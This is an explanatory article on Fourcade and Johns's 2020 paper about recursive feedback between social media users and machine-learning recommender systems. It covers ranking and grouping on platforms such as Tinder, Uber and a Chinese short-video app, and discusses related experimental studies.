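# Fourcade and Johns's "Loops, Ladders and Links": How Social and Machine Learning Shape Each Other

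## The article, its authors and its central claim

*Loops, ladders and links* (2020) is an article by the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the legal scholar Fleur Johns about what happens when people and machine-learning systems learn from each other. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Social media companies use it to decide which posts and advertisements to show a person and which strangers to suggest as friends. Fourcade and Johns argue that users adjust to these decisions, that the systems then learn from the adjusted behaviour, and that this exchange changes how a society ranks and groups its members.

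### Origins

Fourcade and Johns worked together at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, New Jersey, where both held temporary posts in 2019–20. Fourcade, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had written a comparative history of the economics profession before turning to the digital economy. According to the Institute's page *Marion Fourcade*, her project there was "generally theoretical", though it also drew on interviews and observations she had been conducting in the San Francisco Bay Area since 2013. Johns, an international law scholar then at UNSW Sydney, was studying how the United Nations might use satellite images, mobile-phone records and social media posts to supplement official statistics. In UNSW Law's *Impressions from the IAS in Princeton*, she said she had come to like working with "scholarly strangers" from other disciplines.

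Fourcade and Johns presented an early version of the article on 6 November 2019, at an invitation-only workshop that Fourcade had helped to organise. The programme of the Institute for Advanced Study's *Workshop on Social and Ethical Challenges in Machine Learning* (2019) lists their talk as "Machine learning, sociality and solidarity". The article takes its classification of machine-learning methods from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who spoke at the public event that evening. It also relies on a study of the hidden workers behind automated services co-written by Mary Gray, who spoke alongside him.

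*Theory and Society* published the article online on 26 August 2020. By then, the pandemic had sent Johns back to Australia early and moved much of social life onto screens. The article opens with this move to screens, and Fourcade and Johns warn against seeing it as the same activities in a new place, since relations between people change when the medium does. They thank, among others, the editors of the journal's special issue on digital technology, Zukin and Torpey, whose *Editors’ introduction to the special issue on the sociology of digital technology* (2020) describes a shared wish among sociologists to open the "black box" of software and to ask who builds it and who gains. Fourcade and Johns focus less on the inner workings of software than on the interaction between software and its users.

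### The question and the argument

Fourcade and Johns ask which habits and attitudes machine learning encourages in people, how those habits help keep machine-learning systems going, and what kinds of social formation result.

Fourcade and Johns argue that people and learning systems both build understanding by accumulating experience, so both keep needing more data, and people fall into a habit of constant searching. This is the loop of the title. The exchange between people and systems then sorts people. It ranks them, for instance by how visible their posts are, which gives the ladder, and it groups them with others they resemble, which gives the link. Users compete for position and come to depend on the platforms, socially and sometimes economically, so they produce still more data and the ranking deepens. Fourcade and Johns contend that machine learning as companies now use it tends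 to degrade social ties, and that platforms bring in further machine learning to judge and police the groups that earlier systems helped to form. They close with a call for political action. Most of the article's politics rests on competition, dependence and solidarity, which the title doesn't mention.

The subtitle, "the recursivity of social and machine learning", describes the whole argument. Fourcade and Johns do not formally define recursivity, but here it means a relation in which each side's output becomes the other's input, so that both change. For example, someone lingers over a few cooking videos. The system shows her more of them, she chooses among those, and after some months she is posting recipes herself. Her choices now train the system on a taste that the system partly formed. If the recommendations suit her very well, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether the system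 adapted to her or she adapted to it.

### Two kinds of learning

Fourcade and Johns use "social learning" for all the processes through which people, institutions and whole societies take on ways of knowing, acting and relating to one another, and pass them on. This is much broader than its use in psychology, where it often means learning by watching and copying others. A child who picks up grammar from her parents is learning socially, and so is a teenager who borrows the format of a joke going round online. As an example of social learning in government, Fourcade and Johns cite the political scientist Peter Hall on officials who absorb one way of thinking about economic policy, which makes alternatives hard to imagine.

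The definition is broad so that it can include machines. If learning takes place in relations rather than entirely inside one head, the machines a person deals with every day can be part of how she learns, instead of only helping or hindering from outside. But a definition this broad covers nearly every social change and, as Fourcade and Johns add, the absence of change as well. Showing that machine learning affects social learning in this sense therefore shows little unless one says which habit changed and how.

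Fourcade and Johns stay close to the textbook definition of machine learning, which is programming computers to find patterns in existing data, including the results of their own earlier attempts, and to improve at a task without explicit instructions. Throughout the article, the term also covers the labour of poorly paid workers who label images, rate posts and remove offensive material, because most systems could not learn without it. Fourcade and Johns acknowledge that platforms analyse some data by hand or with automation that involves no learning. This caveat matters for their examples because users can seldom tell whether machine learning or one of these other methods produced what they see on screen.

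### Latour, Bourdieu and Wiener

Fourcade and Johns treat software as a participant in society, drawing on actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to found. The theory holds that society consists of associations among people and things, and that the sociologist's job is to trace them. In one of their examples, a car sounds an alarm until the driver buckles the seat belt. The driver, the law, the belt and the alarm together produce the safe conduct, so an account that listed only the people would be incomplete. Their other example is video games, which men are more likely than women to take up. Because this is common knowledge, men, women and institutions can all plan around the association or against it, so it exists both in the world and in people's minds.

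Fourcade and Johns draw on Pierre Bourdieu, another French sociologist, to explain what the mind brings to the exchange. His term *habitus* means the lasting dispositions that a person acquires from social experience, first in the family, without noticing, and later through deliberate teaching. Bourdieu compares someone whose habitus suits her surroundings to a fish in water, which does not feel the water's weight. The article's opening scene can illustrate this. Younger people who already chatted with strangers and found partners by swiping were at home in the online life of 2020, while grandparents opening a WhatsApp account had to learn deliberately what their grandchildren did without thinking.

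Latour spent much of his career attacking explanations that appeal to hidden social structures, and Bourdieu often used such explanations. Fourcade and Johns draw on both without settling the disagreement. They take from Latour the idea that software belongs inside society, and from Bourdieu the idea that repeated experience leaves a lasting mark on a person. The argument needs both, because without that mark a user would be unchanged once she closed the app. Fourcade and Johns are also not fully committed to Latour. Late in the article they admit that he was their "theorist of choice" at the start, and that Gabriel Tarde, who explained social life by imitation, might have been a better one.

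The loop comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses information about the results of its actions to guide what it does next. A thermostat measures the temperature, switches on the heating, and then measures the resulting temperature. Wiener thought that the principle held for living and non-living things alike, and between 1946 and 1953 participants in a series of conferences sponsored by the Macy Foundation looked for such circular processes in biology and in society. The loop that Fourcade and Johns describe changes both the users and the systems, whereas a thermostat follows the same rule after every cycle.

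### Dreyfus's objection

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an early critic of such comparisons between people and machines, and in 1965 he likened artificial intelligence research to alchemy. He argued that people get through the day using skills they cannot put into words, such as knowing how close to stand to a stranger, and that they have these skills because they have bodies and live in situations. Fourcade and Johns quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase for the general point, "we know more than we can tell". Dreyfus thought a machine could never acquire such tacit understanding. Fourcade and Johns add a related doubt, which they trace to Émile Durkheim and Lev Vygotsky among others, that machines are poorly equipped to deal with the shared culture and history that human learning draws on.

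Fourcade and Johns do not try to refute him. They observe that by 2020 machines were recognising images, translating texts and writing short news items, and that some scientists expected computation to decode tacit knowledge too. They then set the matter aside to examine how social and machine learning already interact, whatever machines can or cannot do.

This works as a defence of the claim about interaction. A recommendation system can determine how many people see a joke without understanding it, and those people will still learn from it. The argument never relied on a limit to what machines can do, so better machines would not refute it. But Fourcade and Johns also claim that people and machines share a hunger for data and a way of making meaning by accumulation, and Dreyfus's point still has some force against that claim. If a person sizes up a new colleague through a tacit grasp of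 the situation, while a model arrives at a prediction by adjusting numerical parameters, the resemblance may lie mostly in the word "accumulation". Fourcade and Johns call the two processes only "somewhat comparable". The claim about the loop can hold even if the likeness is weak, since two quite different processes can still influence each other.

### Ranking and grouping

The ideas behind the ladder and the link come from Fourcade's earlier work, especially her 2016 paper "Ordinalization". Ordinal ordering (the ladder) ranks people along one dimension, such as value, priority or probability, as an exam or a sports league does. Nominal ordering (the link) sorts them by similarity and difference, as when people choose friends like themselves. The 2016 paper also included a third principle, counting, which the later article does not use. On a platform, a score that determines how widely a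 post spreads is ordinal, and an algorithm that finds the users whose tastes are closest to a given person's is nominal.

Fourcade and Johns treat the two as ideal types, simplified models that real cases mix. They also say that the distinction maps well onto two families of technique in Domingos's classification: Bayesian methods, which revise an estimated probability as evidence comes in, and analogical methods, which classify a new case by its similarity to known ones. The match is looser than they suggest, since a Bayesian spam filter sorts mail into two kinds and a nearest-neighbour method can just as well predict a score. They partly concede this in a footnote, where they note that clustering methods measure distances on a scale and then cut the scale into groups. This has little effect on their argument, because people respond to the rank or group they see on their screens, not to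 the mathematics that produced it.

Fourcade and the sociologist Kieran Healy had already worked out why such orderings matter for inequality, using markets as their case. *Classification situations* (Fourcade and Healy, 2013) examined consumer credit in the United States. Lenders had once turned many people away. Scoring let them accept more borrowers and charge each according to risk, so more people could borrow, but on terms that varied more widely. As insurers, landlords and employers also began to consult the scores, a person's classification came to shape her prospects in life, much as sociologists had long said her occupation did.

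The second of these studies, Fourcade and Healy's *Seeing like a market* (2017), extended the analysis to digital records in general. They argued that organisations collect all the data they can, often without a clear use for it, and that the resulting scores become a form of capital for the individual, which they named "übercapital". One of their cases, which they take from the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas, already has the shape of a loop. An employer rejects an applicant because of her poor credit score. Still out of work, she may fall behind on her bills, and her score then drops further.

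The applicant in that story is scored but does little else. Fourcade and Healy did note that people come to see themselves through such measures, and Fourcade and Johns make this idea central. They describe a social media user who learns how the system works, performs for it and supplies much of its data. They also give grouping people as much weight as ranking them, whereas the work on credit had dealt mainly with tiers and prices.

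### Evidence

The article is a theoretical essay that draws on other scholars' studies, reporting by outlets such as the BBC, Vox and the *New York Times*, and features that anyone can observe on the platforms. Fourcade and Johns ran no experiment, assembled no data set and describe no sample. They take one example from a memoir by Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and another from a notice on Uber Egypt's website. They quote only one person they had spoken to themselves, a "heavy social media user" who told them that people mimic those they consider worthy of their likes. The remark may come from Fourcade's Bay Area interviews, but they do not say whether it does or how many other people they asked.

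Fourcade and Johns acknowledge the limits of their argument. They take up their questions "indicatively rather than exhaustively", confine the comparison of social and machine learning to places where a large share of the population lives much of its life online, and write for the most part about what machine learning "tends" to do. Their examples are useful because each shows what a mechanism looks like where it operates. The examples can't show how common a mechanism is, since Fourcade and Johns chose cases that illustrate their argument. Many of the studies they cite also cover only how users react to a platform or only what a platform recommends to them. Testing recursivity itself would require records of both over time, detailed enough to show which change came first, and most such records are on the companies' own servers.

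## Loops: why people and machines keep asking for more data

The loop is easiest to follow on a short-video app, which measures almost everything a user does. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe one of China's largest such apps, with more than 400 million daily users. The app offers a typical user about 400 videos a day, and she watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

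Suppose she watches a video of a street cook to the end and presses "like". The platform records both actions and uses records like these to update her embedding, a long list of numbers that represents her tastes. To choose her next videos, it starts with several million candidates, predicts how long she would watch each one and whether she would like or share it, and combines these predictions into a score. The company weights the predictions to suit its business goals. The platform then sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores to her phone, and more of them now show cooking.

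Meanwhile, she learns which actions change her feed and, if she posts videos, which of them get a response. The platform records what she does next.

### Data hunger and the habit of searching

Fourcade and Johns find what they call "data hunger" in both machines and people. A machine-learning model has to handle cases that were not in its training data, so it needs many varied examples to become accurate at all, and usually more after that to improve or just keep up. People become socially capable through contact with others, and the more varied and intense the contact, the more of the social world they absorb. Fourcade and Johns mention parents with money who try to give their children an "all-round" training for this reason.

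"Hunger" is a metaphor in the machine's case, since the company that runs the model, not the model itself, wants more data. The two needs also differ in that a person can have enough socializing for one evening. The argument is more useful on how one need serves the other. Engineers have built social media to collect the traces that people leave anyway and to draw out more of them through playful or addictive features.

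Fourcade and Johns argue that people who live with such systems come to treat searching as a "natural attitude", the philosopher Alfred Schutz's phrase for a stance so habitual that people don't notice taking it. People feel that they ought to "do their own research" on vaccines, religion or cooking, and that a responsible citizen knows how to look things up and form her own opinion. Much of this searching is social. People look for the right people to follow, and when they post something and wait for likes, they are also asking a question. But they may not find out much, because they also learn to choose keywords that bring back what they already expected.

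### Making oneself readable to the machine

People also seek data about themselves. Apps and devices show a person her past behaviour, and she consults it when deciding what to do next. A step counter records her walk in a database, and she may begin to care about the record. The messaging app Snapchat ranks her friendships from most to least important, largely by how often she and each friend interact online. A colleague she talks to every day at work but never messages would come near the bottom. Fourcade and Johns think such displays change what a walk or a friendship means to the people involved, who learn to supply the data that makes them visible.

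This resembles the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that people under observation come to watch and correct themselves. Fourcade and Johns accept the resemblance, and remark that this discipline will be familiar to people who have long lived under heavy surveillance, such as migrants and the poor. But they say the "machine-learnable self" is different. Foucault's self-disciplined person examines herself to conform or improve, whereas their user discovers and builds a self through the data, so producing data matters more to her than examining her conscience.

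The distinction is clearer in theory than in the paper's examples. Someone who checks her steps against a daily target is doing much the same thing Foucault described, with a better instrument. To separate the two cases, a researcher would have to ask people what they want from counting.

Experimental evidence supports the narrower claim that people adjust their behaviour to what they think the machine tracks. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. The player chose songs at random whatever the listener did, so differences between groups came from what the researchers had told them. Participants told that the algorithm relied mostly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it relied mostly on listening time. Those who expected personal recommendations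 at the end also behaved differently from those who did not.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real platforms, though often to make their tastes harder to infer. Some ignored songs they liked because they feared getting too many similar ones. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. Fourcade and Johns discuss evasion mainly among people the state watches, but the survey suggests it is also common among people choosing music.

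Such users have some control over the loop. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) prove for a mathematical model that users who cut back their consumption can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions and still benefit from the platform. The proof assumes that users notice the influence and act on it, which is hard to do while scrolling.

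### Meaning accretion

Fourcade and Johns also find "meaning accretion" in both kinds of learning, the slow build-up of an impression or a prediction from many pieces of data. People form a view of a new acquaintance from many small observations, and the early ones affect how they interpret later ones. A model likewise builds its predictions from many examples, few of which matter much individually. Fourcade and Johns conclude that machine learning gives "far greater weight to experience than to the event", and that the more data a system has taken in, the less any new item can change its predictions.

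Fourcade and Johns use lasting shame as an example. When someone posts intimate pictures of a former partner, other people search for them, share them and copy them, and the platforms' systems learn from this activity. Any good information about the victim that appears later has to compete with all this material, and being true may not help it. The harm is real, but much of it comes from storage and copying, since a search engine that had learned nothing would still find the copies.

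Fourcade and Johns's other example comes from the early pandemic. At the end of February 2020, products related to Covid-19 took less than a week to fill Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. Software trained on normal shopping could not keep up. ScienceAlert reported that one online retailer's AI was ordering stock that no longer matched what was selling.

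How much a new fact counts can be worked out in a simple case. The following example is this reference's own and does not come from Fourcade and Johns. A system keeps a reputation score *m*, the average of *n* past records, each worth +1 if good and −1 if bad. When a new record *x* arrives, the updated average is

m′ = m + (x − m)/(n + 1).

A person with ten bad records has a score of −1, and one good record moves it to about −0.82. With a thousand bad records, the same good record moves it only to about −0.998. This is just what Fourcade and Johns describe. But an engineer can instead give the newest record a fixed weight of, say, 0.1:

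m′ = m + 0.1(x − m).

The score then moves to −0.8 in both cases, however long the history is. Under the first rule, the person with a thousand bad records needs a thousand good ones to get back to zero, while under the second she passes zero with the seventh good one. Whether new facts count for less as a history grows therefore depends on how someone has designed the system, since machine learning itself does not require it.

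The pandemic failures fit this reading, because companies repaired their models. Featurespace, which supplies fraud detection to banks and insurers, revised its software so that a surge in purchases of power tools no longer set off alerts, according to *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*. But someone has to notice a fault before it can be repaired, and some faults are harder to notice than a retailer's warehouse full of the wrong goods. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* describes a hospital algorithm that identifies the sickest cancer patients so that doctors can discuss end-of-life care with them. It took a study to show that the algorithm had become 30% less likely to identify such a patient correctly during the pandemic.

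Past data can also dominate, however the records are weighted, because a recommendation system gets no response to things it never shows. Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, simulated a filter that shows people what it predicts they will find relevant and then trains on their answers. The filter wrongly rated some relevant items as probably irrelevant, and so risked hiding them. These made up 4% of the relevant items in one simulation and 75% in another, which used real ratings. The figures differ too much to quote either as typical. Still, the mechanism gives Fourcade and Johns a better argument than the average does, because giving the newest record a large weight doesn't help if the contrary record never arrives.

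### Competition, dependence and profit

Fourcade and Johns argue that people go on supplying data partly because they compete for recognition. They compare platforms to what Bourdieu called fields, social arenas with their own rules and stakes. People who put effort into competing there collect likes, followers and views, which some can turn into money through advertising, sponsorship or gifts from fans. The article cites a survey in which American and British children preferred being a YouTuber to being an astronaut. It also borrows the German sociologist Georg Simmel's idea that competing trains people to compete. Public counts of likes and followers make it hard for people to avoid comparing themselves with others, and the comparison prompts more activity for the system to record.

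Generosity on a platform is often also self-promotion. From 2009, Twitter users recommended other people's accounts to their followers under the tag #followfriday. This brought those accounts an audience, but it also made the recommenders look generous, and they might expect the favour back.

The design of apps and websites also keeps people asking for more. The infinite scroll, invented in 2006, removed the bottom of the page, where readers might have stopped. Notifications bring them back after they have left. YouTube tuned its recommendations to keep people on the site longer so that it could show them more advertisements. Tristan Harris, who had worked at Google, and Sandy Parakilas, who had worked at Facebook, compared such apps to slot machines because the rewards come irregularly and keep people playing.

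Fourcade and Johns trace these features to profit, whether from targeted advertising or from selling what the data help to build. The profit motive also explains why a company may want a user to keep watching videos even when its model already predicts her taste about as well as it ever will. Another hour of viewing would barely improve the model, but the company can still sell advertisements during that hour. Some of the apparent demand for data is therefore demand for users' attention, which better models would not satisfy.

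Fourcade and Johns worry most about economic dependence. They say less about individuals who cannot put down their phones than about people whose unseen work keeps the platforms running, or whose data make them targets for especially harsh forms of extraction. They note that these burdens fall very unevenly across the world.

### Inertia, and meeting strangers on WeChat

Fourcade and Johns suggest that social and machine learning together may favour inertia at least as much as change, despite digital technology's reputation for overturning things. Companies copy features known to keep data coming and change them in small steps, since a major redesign can upset users' habits. The paper cites a 2014 study which found that big changes to the Facebook timeline caused users psychological stress.

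Their counterexample is the Chinese app WeChat, which had three features for meeting strangers: Shake, Drift Bottle and People Nearby. Users told researchers that they dealt with strangers there in ways they normally would not, and on more equal terms than is usual in Chinese social life. Fourcade and Johns say machine learning enables these features, but pairing people at random should need very little of it. The example is therefore better evidence of what designers can choose to do than of what learning systems tend to do. Fourcade and Johns add that such opportunities to connect do not spread power or money evenly, and that authoritarian governments have also used social media to entrench themselves.

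### A laboratory experiment on feedback

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether contact with a learning system changes how people judge things when they answer for themselves. Their paper, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main one, 50 people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second and said whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" about 65% of the time.

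The network exaggerated the lean because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it again on correct labels with a 3% lean towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they gave it random labels with the same lean, it classified every set as sad. The random labels had no other pattern to learn, so the lean was the best guide to the next label.

Fifty new participants then judged faces alongside the biased network. They answered first, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% in the baseline trials to 56.3% during the interaction, and reached 61.4% in the final block. The overall shift was large by the usual standards of psychology (*d* = 0.84, or 0.84 standard deviations). A comparison group who saw other people's answers showed no significant change. Participants picked up less of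 the bias when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, so labeling the answers "AI" had some effect by itself.

Two further experiments extended the result. In one, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points (*d* = 0.28), while an accurate algorithm improved their estimates (*d* = 0.32). In the other, participants looked at images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards they picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The choices of a control group who looked at abstract patterns did not change significantly.

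This is good evidence for one step in the argument, that repeated contact with a system's output can change a person's own judgement, as the idea of habitus requires. People also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. But the main experiment did not complete the loop, because nobody retrained the network on the last group's answers. It also did not test data hunger, because the participants did not choose what to look at, compete for an audience or have any reason to come back. The questions about faces and dots had right answers, unlike a taste in videos. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts.

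### A field experiment on a working platform

A test closer to the article's subject comes from the Chinese video platform described at the start of this section. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ran a campaign to get people off the app at night, using short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

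The campaign backfired. Late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75% higher than in the control group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, long after the boost had ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of games in the boosted group's recommendations was almost 4% larger than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% smaller. The categories that gained were generally those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign.

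Luo and colleagues explain this with what they call an inaction zone. The system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it collected too few reactions to correct the error. The reminders produced those reactions, and the system updated its estimates of the users' interests and kept recommending related videos. If this is right, the experiment shows the whole loop. It supports the idea of inertia, because the error had persisted until the reminders. It also counts against the idea that the volume of data matters more than any single item. The boost changed at most one in about 400 recommendations in a day's feed, yet this small amount of data on a subject where the system had little had more effect than a great deal of data on subjects it had already learned.

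The explanation remains an inference, because Luo and colleagues observed what the system recommended but not the inside of the model. They consider whether the celebrity videos simply advertised the app or celebrity content. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not rise, as it might have if the videos had advertised the app. Nor was the effect specific to celebrity content, since people became more likely to watch what the app recommended in nearly all categories. It is harder to rule out that feeds may have changed partly because people were now watching later, since the ranking takes the time of day into account. The effect is also surprisingly large, as the estimates imply that one clip of under thirty seconds raised late-night use by 93% during the campaign among the users the boost reached.

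## Ladders and links: how platforms rank and group people

A platform uses much of the data it collects to decide who sees whom. Fourcade and Johns argue that having an account therefore counts for less than it once did, and that doing well by the platform's rules counts for more. On Facebook or Instagram, someone who rarely posts or comments, or whose posts get no reaction, soon becomes less visible to her friends. On Tinder, a dating app where people swipe right to like a profile and left to reject it, a user who stops swiping can't expect the app to keep showing her to others. A user's place on the ladder depends on engagement, the activity the platform records and rewards.

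### How engagement turns into visibility

Data from X, formerly Twitter, give an idea of how strongly engagement and visibility are correlated. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in each of the platform's two feeds. The chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders these and adds posts from other accounts. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the algorithmic feed. Some of this difference must come from timing, since the newest posts have had little time to collect likes, but the difference is probably too large for timing to explain fully.

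Platforms still rank people who stay away. Fourcade and Johns quote the media scholar Taina Bucher, who says that a week without a device gives a platform more data, because "absence provides important pieces of information". If a system predicts that a user will react to her cousin's wedding photo and she doesn't, it may show her less of the cousin. Her silence looks the same whether she has lost interest in her cousin or is ill. Other people can also create data about her by tagging her or commenting on her.

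Uber is the article's clearest example of a platform penalising people for not rating others. In 2020, drivers and passengers rated each other, and the company also ranked both on their behaviour, such as cancelling too many rides. Uber Egypt told passengers on its website that their own rating might fall if they never rated their drivers.

Fourcade and Johns don't consider any of this a misuse of the technology, since any system that aims at efficiency and relevance would end up looking like this. That is a fair defence of Tinder, which says it hides inactive profiles to avoid wasting other people's time. It is a weaker defence of Uber Egypt, which lowers the scores of passengers who never rate anyone. The rule gets more ratings out of passengers, but it makes the scores a worse guide for drivers, because a passenger who never rates anyone may still be polite in the car.

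### Working at one's position

Users who understand that activity brings visibility spend more time being active. Fourcade and Johns describe people "grinding", for example by liking every post in their feed, and an industry of analytics apps that advise people on how to rank higher. Someone who uses one of these apps has to manage both the platform and the app that measures her performance on it.

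These efforts may soon stop working. Fourcade and Johns cite Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A like is useful to a platform as long as people press the button because they enjoyed the post. Once many people press it to get noticed, likes predict enjoyment less well. Engineers then have a reason to give them less weight, which leaves someone who has spent weeks liking everything with little to show for it.

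Goodhart's law mainly explains why the platform's measure gets worse, though. Users would waste effort even if the measure stayed perfect, because a feed has only so many places near the top. If everyone posts twice as often, they all do more work for roughly the same rank.

People with money can pay for visibility. In 2020, a paid LinkedIn account greatly improved a user's chance of being seen, and Tinder sold "boosts" for $1.99 that put a profile near the top of other people's queues for 30 minutes. Instagram and Twitter followers were also for sale. Wealthier users could hire a freelancer to run their profiles, perhaps through Upwork, which itself ranks freelancers by client ratings and job success scores. Since then, the largest platforms have begun selling this kind of advantage through standard subscriptions. Twitter began selling its blue verification badge in late 2022 and advertised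 higher placement in replies as a benefit, and Meta introduced a paid badge for Facebook and Instagram in 2023.

### Race, language and a five-star scale

People also bring advantages to platforms that they did not buy. Fourcade and Johns cite experiments in which online workers judged Twitter users. Being attractive made users seem more trustworthy, and being Black made them seem less so. Fourcade and Johns also cite research finding that people in India who use both Hindi and English on social media tend to express positive feelings in English and to complain or swear in Hindi. One explanation, which Fourcade and Johns call speculative, is that English carries more prestige. The first finding concerns the judgements that lead people to like or follow someone, and the second concerns which language people choose, so neither shows that a platform gave anyone less visibility.

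A study of a home-services platform in the United States and Canada gives better evidence that an existing inequality can affect people's incomes through a score, though it concerns rating scales, not machine learning. As Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*, Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles analysed 69,971 customer ratings for a 2025 article in *Nature*. White workers averaged 4.79 stars out of five and non-white workers 4.72. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the platform replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without telling customers in advance, the racial gaps in ratings and income disappeared.

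On the old scale, 85% of customers gave five stars, so four stars was a low rating even when the customer meant it as praise. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* explains that this left room for small, often unconscious biases. In follow-up online experiments, people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. Using thumbs instead of stars reduced the effect of these beliefs, as did telling people who were using the stars to consider only whether the work was good or bad.

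A before-and-after comparison on one platform can't rule out other changes made at the same time, but the experiments make the scale the most likely cause. The study covered only men, and the researchers call for replication. It is still useful for thinking about ladders. A difference of 0.07 stars would hardly matter to a customer choosing between two plumbers, but it became a 9% gap in pay because the platform tied pay to very small differences in rating. An average of 4.72 also looks exact, and Fourcade and Johns note that people are more likely to think a rating is deserved when it is crisp and clear.

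### Nearest neighbours

A low position can also feel like exclusion. Someone who follows other people and likes their posts but gets nothing back learns, in public, that she isn't part of the group. Fourcade and Johns use this point to move from ranking to grouping.

The simplest grouping method looks for a user's nearest neighbours, the people whose recorded tastes are closest to hers. Suppose Ana has liked videos 1, 2 and 3. Ben has liked 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Chloe has liked 3, 5 and 6. Ana shares three likes with Ben and one with Chloe, so Ben is her nearest neighbour, and the system recommends video 4, which he liked and she hasn't seen. If she likes it too, she shares four likes with Ben, and her next recommendation is even more likely to come from his list.

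Such systems benefit from homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Because people have learned to be wary of strangers, they respond more predictably when a list such as Facebook's "People You May Know" shows them familiar kinds of people. The list then gives them fewer chances to meet anyone else. Fourcade and Johns cite a 2020 report that TikTok tended to recommend accounts whose profile pictures resembled that of the account a user had started from, including in race. If people mostly follow others of their own race, a system that matches accounts by their followers will reproduce this racial division even without analysing photographs.

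Predictable users are easier to classify. If Ana had liked half of Ben's videos and half of Chloe's, the system would have made two weak guesses instead of one strong one, and had more trouble finding an audience for her own posts. Fourcade and Johns argue that people learn from this to "play to type". Other users add to the pressure by abusing or dropping those who act out of character. A more uniform network can also be worth more to the company, because its members' behaviour is easier to predict and the predictions are easier to sell.

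### Finding new types

Platforms also have reasons to loosen these groupings. Extreme consistency bores people, so companies have added features that help users explore. Fourcade and Johns also argue that large data sets can reveal combinations of traits that nobody had treated as a type.

Their example comes from Christopher Wylie's memoir of his time at Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used improperly obtained Facebook data in the 2016 US presidential campaign. Wylie and his colleagues spent hours trying odd combinations of attributes in consumer data they had bought. One day they looked for donors to anti-gay churches who also shopped at organic food stores. They found a handful, and Wylie met one in Fairfax County, Virginia. She wore yoga pants and liked kombucha, but she was a fire-and-brimstone conservative on religion and sexuality. Wylie wondered how a pollster would ever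 classify her.

Fourcade and Johns say that only machine learning allowed the firm to claim it could target such people. But the search Wylie describes didn't need machine learning, because the analysts thought of the combination themselves and could look it up with an ordinary database query. A clustering method would be more impressive, since it can group people by shared traits that no analyst thought to ask about. Fourcade and Johns are more convincing when they borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's phrase "engine, not a camera". The handful of donors had no connection with one another until somebody put them on a list. If a campaign then sends them all the same advertisements, they may begin to have something in common.

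### Tinder: from desirability to taste

Tinder once ranked its users with a hidden desirability score modelled on Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. After each chess game, a player's rating *R* changes according to the result and the opponent's rating *Q*:

R′ = R + K(S − E), where E = 1/(1 + 10^((Q − R)/400)).

*S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the result the ratings predict, and *K* controls how much a rating changes. If *K* is 20, a player rated 1400 gains about 15 points for beating someone rated 1600 and about 5 for beating someone rated 1200. Tinder never published its own formula. According to Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019), a user's score rose when a more desirable person liked her back, and she would then presumably see more attractive people.

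In 2019, Tinder announced that it had stopped using the score. Fourcade and Johns interpret the change as a move from ranking towards grouping by taste, presumably to make rejection less painful. Tinder now compares photos, so someone who likes people pictured at festivals will see more festival-goers, and the app will show her profile to people who have liked photos similar to hers. But Tinder also says that it adjusts what people see according to how often others like or reject their profiles, and that using the app regularly puts a user "more front and center". Engadget thought the new system sounded much like the old one, and suspected its purpose was to increase engagement and sales.

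So the ladder is still there, with a link added. The change can't have spared users much shame either, because they could never see the score. Getting few matches hurt them, and people whom others often reject can still expect few.

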